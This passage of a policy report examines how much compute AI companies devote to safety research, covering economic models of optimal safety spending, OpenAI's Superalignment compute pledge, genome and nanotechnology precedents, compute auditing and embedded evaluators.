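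This ratio compares two very different kinds of spending. Most of the investment pays for data centres and chips, many of which will be used to run models for customers, not to train new ones. The safety figure leaves out AI companies' own safety spending. Adding Anthropic's $250 million or so of safety compute to the $140 million would cut the ratio from 10,000 to 1 to about 3,600 to 1, before counting any other company.

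A ratio of 10,000 to 1 can still give a rough idea of how small independent safety research is next to the whole AI boom, which may be what worries someone who doesn't trust companies to study their own products. But it doesn't measure how far a company is from reserving a third of its research budget for safety. The ratio of 16 to 1 is much more relevant to that, and the target is 2 to 1.

The ratio of 16 to 1 comes from a company that presents itself as unusually concerned about safety. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may not do as well, so the ratio for the industry could be considerably worse.

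### What it would take to reach a third

Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute and gives 6 of them to safety, the same share as Anthropic in July. For safety to get half as much compute as capability research with the total unchanged, safety has to rise to about 33 units and capability research has to fall from 94 to about 67, a cut of 29%. If the company keeps capability research at 94 units, safety has to rise to 47, nearly eight times its current amount, and the company needs 41 more units of compute.

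For a company with Anthropic's 2025 research compute, one unit would be worth $41 million. The company could move about $1.1 billion of compute from capabilities to safety, or buy about $1.7 billion of new compute for safety. Buying more would be less disruptive, but a company that signs its compute contracts a year or more ahead couldn't do it quickly.

Both calculations assume that the company isn't growing, but the leading AI companies are growing very fast. If a company's research compute tripled in a year, as OpenAI's total compute spending was due to in 2026, it could give a third of the new total to safety and still more than double the compute for capability research.

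| | Safety | Capability | Total | Change in capability research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 6 | 94 | 100 | – |
| A third, by moving compute | 33 | 67 | 100 | −29% |
| A third, by adding compute | 47 | 94 | 141 | None |
| A third, after the total triples | 100 | 200 | 300 | +113% |
| 12%, after the total triples | 36 | 264 | 300 | +181% |

With safety at 6%, the company's capability research would have grown to 282 units, so reserving a third for safety would again leave it with 29% less than it could have had. But a company may find it easier to give up part of its growth than to take chips away from teams that already use them, and a government may find it easier to persuade companies to accept a rule that only reduces their growth.

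Growth makes the target harder for the safety teams to meet, because they would have to find good uses for nearly 17 times as much compute within a year. Even doubling the safety share to 12% would give them six times as much. Agents could use some of it on faults that people already know how to measure, but for the rest, a few hundred researchers would have to think of many new experiments quickly.

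## What economic models say about the right amount

Anthropic gave safety about 6% of its research compute in one week, but judging whether that is too little requires an estimate of the right amount. Some economists have tried to work one out from what people will pay to avoid dying. Others have modelled how a company should divide its chips, or what rival companies would do if nobody intervened. Their answers are shares of different things, so 1% in one model can be far more money than 25% in another.

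### What people will pay to avoid a small risk of death

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled to one death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would pay $10 million in total and avoid one death on average. US government agencies use a value of about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The newsletter Platypus Economics gives the example of airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives. That is $1.2 million per life saved, well below the $10 million agencies use.

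Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies the same figure to AI. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. This is more than the annual US gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which is about $85,000. But avoiding the risk protects decades of remaining life, so people could spread the payment over many years. Over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person.

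Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. He claims only that people accept large costs to avoid risks of this size, not that the amount was right.

The $100,000 is the most a person would pay to remove the whole risk, and it doesn't show that the money would remove it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) has the same limitation. It finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to make AI completely safe, even if the risk is only about 1%, the paper's figure for the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view. The paper concludes that underinvestment in safety is "colossal", but this follows only if spending can make AI much safer.

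### How Jones gets from a risk to a budget

Jones's model includes the effect of the spending. A typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI, which may kill everyone once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The person chooses the spending x that maximises

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y.

Here y is income, c is consumption and u(c) is the benefit the person gets from consumption. δ(x) is the chance of extinction given spending x, V is the value of the rest of the person's life if they survive, and β makes future benefits count for slightly less. The person should increase x until another dollar spent on it would add only as much to the expected value of future life as that dollar would add to u(c) if spent on consumption.

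The risk falls with spending according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes it. In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1% and spending can remove half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, bringing the total down to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would bring it down only to 0.625%, because the easiest gains come first.

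With these numbers, the model's best amount is 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The calculation places no value on future generations. The table gives Jones's results when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
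| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A statistical life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

More effective spending can lower the best amount, as in the 80% case, because less money does the job.

Nobody knows the true values of the model's parameters, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations. It was zero in 33.1%, leaving fewer than 2% in which it was positive but below 1% of GDP. The 65.1% depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it isn't the probability that heavy spending is right. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10% instead of 2%, the figure rose to 86.5%.

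### When the money achieves little

The best amount falls to zero when even the first dollar buys too little safety. In Jones's baseline, this happens if spending is one-fifth as effective, or if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. The drop is abrupt, from 7.2% of GDP if spending a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk to zero if it would remove 15%. No one has measured how much of the risk that spending would remove, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since the world has never spent anything like a year's GDP on AI safety.

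The baseline result also seems to contain a mistake about costs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The March 2025 version of the model appears to use ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption to calculate the cost.

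If the formula counts all ten years of lost consumption, the best amount in the baseline is zero, because the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. Heavy spending is then justified only if the risk is higher or people have some concern for future generations. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The corrected formula gives about 8% of GDP with an initial risk of 5%, and a little under 3% with a 1% risk and concern for one future generation. The simulations use the uncorrected formula, so the 65% figure is probably much too high as well.

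A simpler test compares the cost per person with the value of reducing that person's risk of death. Spending 1% of US GDP, nearly $300 billion a year, would cost each American $850 a year, or $8,500 over ten years. At $10 million a life, that is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should therefore support the spending if they think it would remove at least about a twelfth of that risk.

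Smaller increases would need to reduce the risk by much less to be worthwhile. An extra $3 billion a year, roughly what the company with the $10 billion research budget would have to move to reach a third, would be worth it to Americans if it cut a 1% risk by about a thousandth. The value-of-life argument is therefore a good reason to spend several times what the world spends now, but a much weaker reason to spend 1% of GDP. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

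### Slower growth and a tax on chips

Jones assumes that people pay for safety by consuming less, and that AI arrives on the same date whatever they spend. But a company that moves staff or chips from capability research to safety may also delay the benefits of AI. Jones dealt with that trade-off in an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

Platypus Economics uses Jones's framework to consider an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of catastrophe. After 40 years, people would be about 45 times richer, with a one-in-three chance that the catastrophe had happened. Someone who benefits equally from every 10% rise in income, however rich they already are, would take this bet, but someone who thinks extra wealth eventually adds little to life would refuse it. AI that cured diseases could change the second person's mind, since it might lower their total risk of dying.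 Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking in that case, so people who expect medical breakthroughs have a reason to want safety funded with new money instead of money moved from capability research.

At the end of the 2025 paper, Jones asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and spend the revenue on safety research. He doesn't model the tax or suggest a rate. The tax would make companies pay something for the risk they impose on others, and the revenue would support research that no single company has enough reason to fund. If chip sales were $500 billion a year (a hypothetical figure), a 5% tax would raise up to $25 billion. That is less than 0.1% of US GDP, but about 25 times the total Coefficient expects to give in AI grants in 2026.

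The tax would also make safety experiments more expensive. A government could exempt the chips used for them, but it would then have to distinguish safety research from capability research, as it would with a reserved budget share.

According to Platypus Economics, Jones is now on leave from Stanford and working at Anthropic, but he wrote both papers before the move. Anthropic would pay a chip tax, either directly or through higher compute prices, so readers may want to be somewhat more cautious about anything he writes on the tax now.

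### Dividing one company's chips

A company that wants more compute for safety must take it from customers or capability research, at least until it can buy more. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks which it should take from. The scenario starts from the same split as before (50% for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers). It covers the 18 months from the Automated Coder milestone to AI that outperforms the top human experts, during which the company's compute doubles every six months.

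The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its probability per month, if it hasn't happened yet, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S),

where F is how capable the AI is and Ḟ is how fast it is improving. The first term, h, is the danger of having such capable AI around for another month. The second, k, is the danger of each step towards a more capable model. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which reduces both. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research before each step, but also means more months of exposure at each level.

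Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no compute of its own, because a company learns from the models it already runs. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth.

A regulator in the model tries to minimize the probability of catastrophe within two limits. Customers can lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no advance in capability can be delayed by more than 12 months. If the regulator takes compute only from customers and keeps the shares constant, safety can have 14.8% of all compute, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%.

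The regulator does better by spending early, because safety knowledge gained early protects against nearly all the later danger, and customers lose less by giving up compute while models are weaker. Among rules that take compute only from customers, the best Gan found starts with more than a third of all compute in safety, then cuts the share in steps until it is back to 5% when AI is halfway to the final level. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%.

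If the starting probability is 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%. The total danger over the period falls by about 49% in both cases. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and none of these probabilities is a forecast. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the 75% to 40%, a figure also based on the project's judgement. If safety research is much less productive than Gan assumed, the same compute would achieve less.

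Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute depends mainly on how much compute customers can use once capability research finishes. Taking compute from capability research reduces the danger by 25% more per unit, because it also gives safety researchers extra time. But it delays better models and the date when capability research finishes and releases its chips. If customers can use all those chips at once, their share jumps to 95%, so they lose more from a delay than from giving up some compute earlier. If they can't use the extra chips, capability research should give up compute too. The loss is the same from either source when customers can use 63.5% of the compute at the end.

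Under other plausible assumptions the answer changes. If capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, a small cut to it causes little delay, so the compute should come from research no matter what customers can use. Anthropic's prospectus implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan therefore thinks that extra safety compute there should come from capability research. This is uncertain because the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%. If customers gave up more than about 30% of their services, capability research would also be the better source of any further compute.

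Gan also tests rules that a regulator must set before knowing how well safety research works. Misjudging the research's productivity does little harm, but failing to anticipate capability spillovers can leave the probability of catastrophe several percentage points higher than necessary.

The regulator in this model controls one company, and the 12-month limit represents that company's rivals. A real rival could speed up if it saw the company slow down.

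### What rivals do to each other

In race models, there is no regulator and each developer chooses its own balance between speed and safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model's Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choices, the danger can grow with more teams and more hostility between them, especially if taking risks helps a team more than skill does. The danger also grows when the teams know more about each other. One reason may be that a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows it could catch up by cutting a few precautions.

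*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. As in the race that Askell and colleagues describe, each firm spends less on safety than would be best for them all. In this model, that happens because a firm's safety spending lowers the risk of catastrophe for every firm, but only that firm falls behind. If the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely.

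Once there are enough firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. According to the article, if one firm could convincingly commit to going slowly, its rivals should slow down too. A reserved budget share could serve as that commitment, but only if rivals could check that the firm wasn't meeting its target by relabelling other work as safety research.

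More competitors make the race more dangerous in some models but not in others. In Polborn's (2025) model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and additional ones make everyone less reckless. Breaking up or merging AI companies could therefore reduce or increase the danger, depending on which model is closer to the truth.

### When cheaper safety makes the race worse

A grant or a tax break that makes safety research cheaper can lead companies to race harder. Suppose two companies compete for $100 billion. If they go at the same speed, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a company that races against a careful rival wins 80% of the time. A careful winner causes a disaster 2% of the time and a racing winner 70% of the time, and neither company earns anything if there is a disaster. A subsidy then pays for a new safety technique that halves both of those risks. The table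 gives each company's average earnings. (All these numbers are invented.)

| What the company does | What its rival does | Before the technique | After the technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is careful | Is careful | $49 billion | $49.5 billion |
| Races | Is careful | $24 billion | $52 billion |
| Is careful | Races | $19.6 billion | $19.8 billion |
| Races | Races | $15 billion | $32.5 billion |

Before the technique is introduced, each company earns more by being careful, whatever its rival does, so both are careful and the chance of disaster is 2%. Afterwards, each earns more by racing, so both race and the chance of disaster rises to 35%. Both also earn less than if they had both stayed careful.

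This happens when fear of disaster had held the companies back, and the new technique makes racing safe enough to be profitable but still quite dangerous. A technique that cut the danger of racing below 2% would leave society safer even if both companies raced. If a rule kept both companies careful, the original technique would halve the chance of disaster to 1%. Subsidies for safety and limits on speed may therefore work better together than subsidies alone.

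In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety improves at a steady rate that they can't affect. Even if safety improves almost as fast as AI can, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race. Gan notes in a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), that a low risk of disaster can keep the firms in this model racing permanently, while a high risk rules this out. Fudenberg and Koh's model doesn't include the cost of safety research, so it supports the logic of the example but doesn't show how likely such a reversal is.

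The effect of cheaper compute is also uncertain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the risk of catastrophe can rise or fall, depending on whether the number of firms is above a threshold. According to the Harris School article, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then pursue both AGI and safety.

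Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study compute prices and safety subsidies in a race where developers divide the compute they buy between safety and performance. Jones's chip tax would raise the price of compute. If companies responded by cutting safety experiments first, the tax could increase the danger unless the research it funded made up for the cuts.

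### Could a model produce a third?

The race models explain why companies may spend too little on safety, but they don't give a percentage for a real company. Gan's model can produce a safety share of one third, but only after someone decides how much customers should give up. A constant 14.8% of all compute is about 23% of research compute, because customers use the rest of the compute. The table applies Gan's formula to larger customer sacrifices, with capability research kept at 50% of all compute.

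| Services customers lose | Safety's share of all compute | Safety's share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 15% | 23% |
| 25% | 25% | 33% |
| 34.5% | 31% | 38% |
| 69% | 46% | 48% |

Someone who thinks customers should lose about a quarter of their services during those 18 months would therefore put a third of research compute into safety. Gan chose 11.5% as a policy setting and does not claim that it is the right sacrifice. A constant share is also not the best rule in the model. The best rule that takes compute only from customers puts at least 40% of research compute into safety at the start and about 9% at the end.

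Jones's model gives spending as a share of GDP, which is much larger than any research budget. If five companies each spent $50 billion a year on AI research (another invented figure), a third of the total would be about $83 billion, or less than 0.3% of US GDP. Spending 1% of GDP would cost more than the five companies' combined research budgets. Jones also counts any spending that lowers the risk from AI, which could include defences against engineered viruses as well as safety research at AI companies. Someone could accept his 1% of GDP and still think a third of a company's research budget was too much, if the money would do more good elsewhere.

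## Whether promised shares have been kept

Few institutions have promised a fixed share of their research resources to safety or ethics. OpenAI's promise is closest to the current proposals, and it came a few months before Bengio and colleagues asked for a one-third share. The US government's programmes on the human genome and nanotechnology have longer records, though they concern money rather than computing power.

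### OpenAI's 20%

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. The team needed a lot of compute because it hoped to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person and then run it on a vast scale.

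OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023. That amount is fixed, so its share of the total shrinks whenever the company gets more chips. It was also unclear how OpenAI would spread the compute over the four years. According to a source in Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, nobody told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1–2% for three years and most of it in the fourth.

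Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year when it made the promise, and its total then tripled every year. Its spending on compute grows about that fast, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The table gives the share of all compute that safety would get under each reading of the promise.

| Year | Total compute | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit a year, then 17 |
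|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| All four years | 4,000 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

A fifth of all the compute in those four years would be 800 units. That is 10 times as much as the most generous reading and 40 times as much as the other two. (Some people at the time thought "secured" included chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the base larger.)

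Anthropic made no such promise, but its spending shows how quickly a fixed base becomes outdated. According to You, the company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. A fifth of the 2023 figure is about $87 million, or 0.2% of the 2026 annual rate.

Even as a fixed quantity, a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute would have been a very large budget for the Superalignment team, which had only about 25 people left at the end. But many people understood "20%" as a lasting share of the company's resources, which is a much bigger promise.

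### What the team received

The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other work. A few days later, Kahn reported in Fortune that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team, it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

These sources said the team got its compute through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for projects that came up between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control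 a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and some may have had grievances. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

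On a literal reading, OpenAI couldn't have broken its four-year promise after ten months, since it could have saved most of the compute for the last year. That is a weakness of the promise. OpenAI set no yearly minimum and asked nobody outside the company to check compliance, so the team had nothing to appeal to when managers refused its requests. Kahn's sources thought only Sutskever had enough influence to win the argument over compute, and he played no part in the team's work after November 2023.

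### How the promise changed

In a letter from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz that summer, five US senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research or, if it would not honour the promise, what percentage it was dedicating. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that it would keep its promise of 20% for safety-related research "over multiple years", according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). He added that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company rather than a single team. Altman then wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", as NDTV reported.

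OpenAI had some basis for this, since the 2023 announcement said the company expected "many teams to contribute". But the announcement promised the compute for the problem of controlling superintelligent AI, and described OpenAI's work on the safety of current models, including misuse and bias, as additional. The 2024 statements let the company count that work too. Altman also left out "secured to date", so his version could be read as promising far more compute for a much vaguer purpose. Neither statement gave a figure for how much compute safety work had received so far.

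OpenAI does not appear to have published an account of the compute since then. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim to have kept the original promise. In the example above, a company that had given no compute to safety for three years could deliver all 20 units in the fourth year with 0.7% of that year's compute. Altman's wording could make even a full fifth easy to reach, because OpenAI's new safety monitoring is surely a "safety effort". If the 20% overhead that Constantin reported applied to all the company's compute, monitoring alone would supply 17 of the promised 20 percentage points.

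The New Yorker investigated Altman's record in 2026. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an online summary of the article, puts the Superalignment team's real allocation at 1–2%, often on the company's oldest hardware. This evidence is second-hand, and it is unclear whether the percentages refer to OpenAI's compute in July 2023 or to its total at the time. Tech Brew quotes Altman as telling the magazine that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". An auditor would need to know whether safety-adjacent projects count toward the promised share.

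### The genome project's ethics programme

The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, shows that an institution can keep a reserved share for decades. James Watson, who led the part run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had promised to spend a share of its budget on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics (ELSI). That share is usually given as 3% at first and 5% later. Congress made 5% the legal minimum in 1993.

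The ethics money was a share of the genome programme's yearly research budget, so it grew whenever that budget did. Congress could check the spending through the ordinary budget process, and anyone could see which grants NIH had made. The law also let the director spend less in a year when too few good proposals came in. A similar exception for AI safety would reduce the pressure to spend money badly, though a company that judged its own proposals could use it as an excuse to spend less.

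The ELSI programme mainly paid academics to study genetic privacy, informed consent, how people respond to genetic tests, and discrimination by employers and insurers. Its steady funding helped to create a field of research that hardly existed before. Its supporters can also point to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars US employers and health insurers from using genetic information against people. ELSI research informed the long debate before that law, but patients' groups and politicians also campaigned for it, so nobody can say how much the programme contributed.

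Critics complained that the programme produced a lot of scholarship but had little influence on policy. A congressional committee made this criticism as early as 1992, because the programme had no clear way to turn its findings into rules. Funding scholars separately doesn't produce a collective recommendation, and no government agency had to respond to what they found. Some critics also doubted that researchers who relied on the genome project for money would challenge it.

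NIH could classify its spending much more easily than an AI company could. A law professor's study of insurance discrimination is easy to tell apart from gene sequencing, so NIH could have counted little of its ethics work as genome science too. The programme is therefore good evidence that a legal minimum can protect a budget, but it offers little evidence about whether a company could account honestly for a safety share when the same experiment serves both safety and other purposes.

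### How much nanotechnology money went to safety

The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates federal research on very small materials and devices, had that harder problem. It never had a fixed minimum for safety spending. Agencies reported how much they spent on environmental, health and safety research, and critics wanted the share raised to about 10% of the total.

The government's figure for 2005 was about $38 million, or roughly 3% of the initiative's budget. Andrew Maynard, a scientist at a Washington research project on new nanotechnologies, went through the projects one by one and reported in 2006 that only about $11 million, or about 1% of the budget, had gone to research highly relevant to risk.

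In 2008, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined 119 projects that agencies had reported as safety research for 2006. It concluded that 22 of them, with about 18% of the money, were mainly about something else. Many of these looked for ways to use nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards, rather than studying whether nanotechnology itself was dangerous.

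About four-fifths of the reported money was genuine by GAO's standard, but less than a third was by Maynard's. The two reviews covered different years, but the gap is probably due more to their criteria. Maynard asked whether a project was highly relevant to risk, while GAO asked only whether risk was its main subject. An AI company could expect similar disputes even if it reported honestly. GAO partly blamed poor guidance on classifying research with several aims. It also found relevant work missing from the official total, so not all the errors inflated that total.

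Both reviews were possible because the agencies had lists of individual projects. A reviewer who disagreed with the government's definition could sort the projects again and calculate a new total. Outsiders could not do this if an AI company published only a percentage.

### Checking the total

To check what share of its compute an AI company devotes to safety research, an auditor would first need to know the company's total compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives outside estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research and for running their models. It counts the compute a developer uses separately from the compute it owns, because some developers rent most of theirs. A rule that applied only to owned chips could therefore miss most of a company's research. Outside estimates could reveal that a company had left half its chips out of its reported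 total, but they are too rough to show whether it devoted 31% or 33% of its compute to safety.

The auditor should also measure computing power rather than count chips. If a company gives safety 20% of its chips, but these are old and run a third as fast as the rest, safety gets only about 8% of the computing power. This would matter a great deal if the report about the Superalignment team's old hardware is true.

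### Rules for mixed work

The company and the auditor would then have to agree on what counts as safety research, preferably before the work begins. If a team can choose the label afterwards, it will be tempted to relabel a failed capability experiment as safety research and to keep quiet about a commercial success that began as safety research.

Projects that serve both safety and capabilities need their own counting rule. Anthropic's cautious rule counts evenly balanced projects as capability work, which gives teams a reason to describe such a project as 51% safety. Splitting each project's compute between the two aims would remove that threshold, but it would require guessing the split for every project, and small exaggerations could add up. Counting only work with no capability benefit would be the hardest rule to game, but it would discourage some of the most useful research.

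A company could report two figures instead of relying on one rule. As a hypothetical example, if 8% of its research compute went to purely safety work and another 15% went to mixed projects, it could report a range of 8–23%. A regulator could apply the legal minimum to the lower figure and use the upper one to check whether mixed work was growing suspiciously fast.

### What compute records can and cannot show

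Companies that share chips among many teams need records of who uses them. A typical record could show who started a job, which chips it used, how long it ran, and which model and data it involved. An auditor could use these records to check the total, how much each team received, and whether a safety team got its chips when it asked for them. If OpenAI kept its quarterly budgets and the Superalignment team's flex requests, an auditor could probably settle most of the dispute over that team in a few days.

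Compute records can't show why someone ran a job. Suppose two teams each train a model on people's ratings of its answers, one to make it refuse dangerous requests and the other to make it more pleasant for customers. The jobs could use the same chips, software and starting model for the same length of time. An auditor would have to read the data and project plans to tell them apart. Even an honest plan records only the original purpose, and the company may later use the result in a product.

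Chip-hours are also a poor guide to how much a job advances capabilities. Epoch AI points out that training models to reason often improves them more per unit of compute than other late-stage training does. A company that mislabelled 2% of its compute could therefore hide more than 2% of its capability progress. The records also don't show whether the safety research was any good, so a company could meet its target by repeating a useless experiment.

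An auditor could deal with some of these problems by inspecting a random sample of the chip-hours in the safety total. The sample should be of chip-hours rather than jobs because one large training run can use more compute than thousands of small experiments. For each sampled chip-hour, the auditor would read the project plan and results and talk to the researchers. If 20 of 200 were mislabelled, the auditor could be 95% confident that the true rate was between about 7% and 15%. That would be precise enough to catch a company that had inflated its safety share by half, although the auditor would still have to use judgement on mixed projects.

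### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders began to get some of the necessary access in 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers information about its compute commercially sensitive, so it prefers to show the details to evaluators who can then publish their conclusions. Such evaluators are also supposed to monitor how Anthropic divides its compute.

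Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Not seeing the architecture could make a reserved share harder to audit, because an evaluator may not be able to tell whether an experiment labelled as interpretability also tests a new model design.

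Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike banks, which can't choose their regulators, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this raises doubts about independence. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. Those on the lowest of three levels of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

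OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can see some of the company's models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Their tasks include looking for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and judging the quality of its alignment tests. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The 20% pledge therefore still has no outside auditor.

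The programme's rules would also make a budget dispute hard to investigate. Assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with an employee not on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Almost everything the public knows about the refused compute requests came from current and former employees. Under these rules, an assessor who heard the same story would need the budget records before publishing it.

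OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This is reasonable for a trial of model safety, but auditing a budget is a different job. According to thezvi, Apollo's team will stay for four months and Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. If OpenAI still reviews compute budgets every quarter, Apollo would see one or two reviews and Transluce might see none. An auditor of a yearly share would have to stay much longer and see the requests that managers refused as well as those they approved.

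## What prizes have achieved

A prize doesn't need the kind of audit that a reserved share does, but a good result doesn't prove that the prize worked. Somebody might have produced it anyway, or competitors might have dropped equally useful work to enter. Organisers also tailor each prize to its own problem, which makes prizes hard to compare. Challenge Works (2026), which runs prizes, acknowledges that systematic evidence on whether prizes cause innovation is "still emerging".

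### A century of farm machinery

The richest data come from the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which offered prizes for new farm machines at its yearly shows. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) reports that inventors entered 15,032 inventions between 1839 and 1939, and the society made 1,986 awards. The society published its list of prizes a year ahead, and its engineers tested the entries, often on working farms. If no entry was good enough, the judges withheld the prize. In 1877 the society offered a gold medal for a machine that could bind cut corn into sheaves. No entry worked well enough, so the society kept the competition open, and the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick won a year later with an improved machine.

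The cash prizes were only around a third of the price of one winning machine. Manufacturers complained that even the winners didn't recover their costs, but they kept entering because farmers trusted the society's judgement, which made an award excellent advertising.

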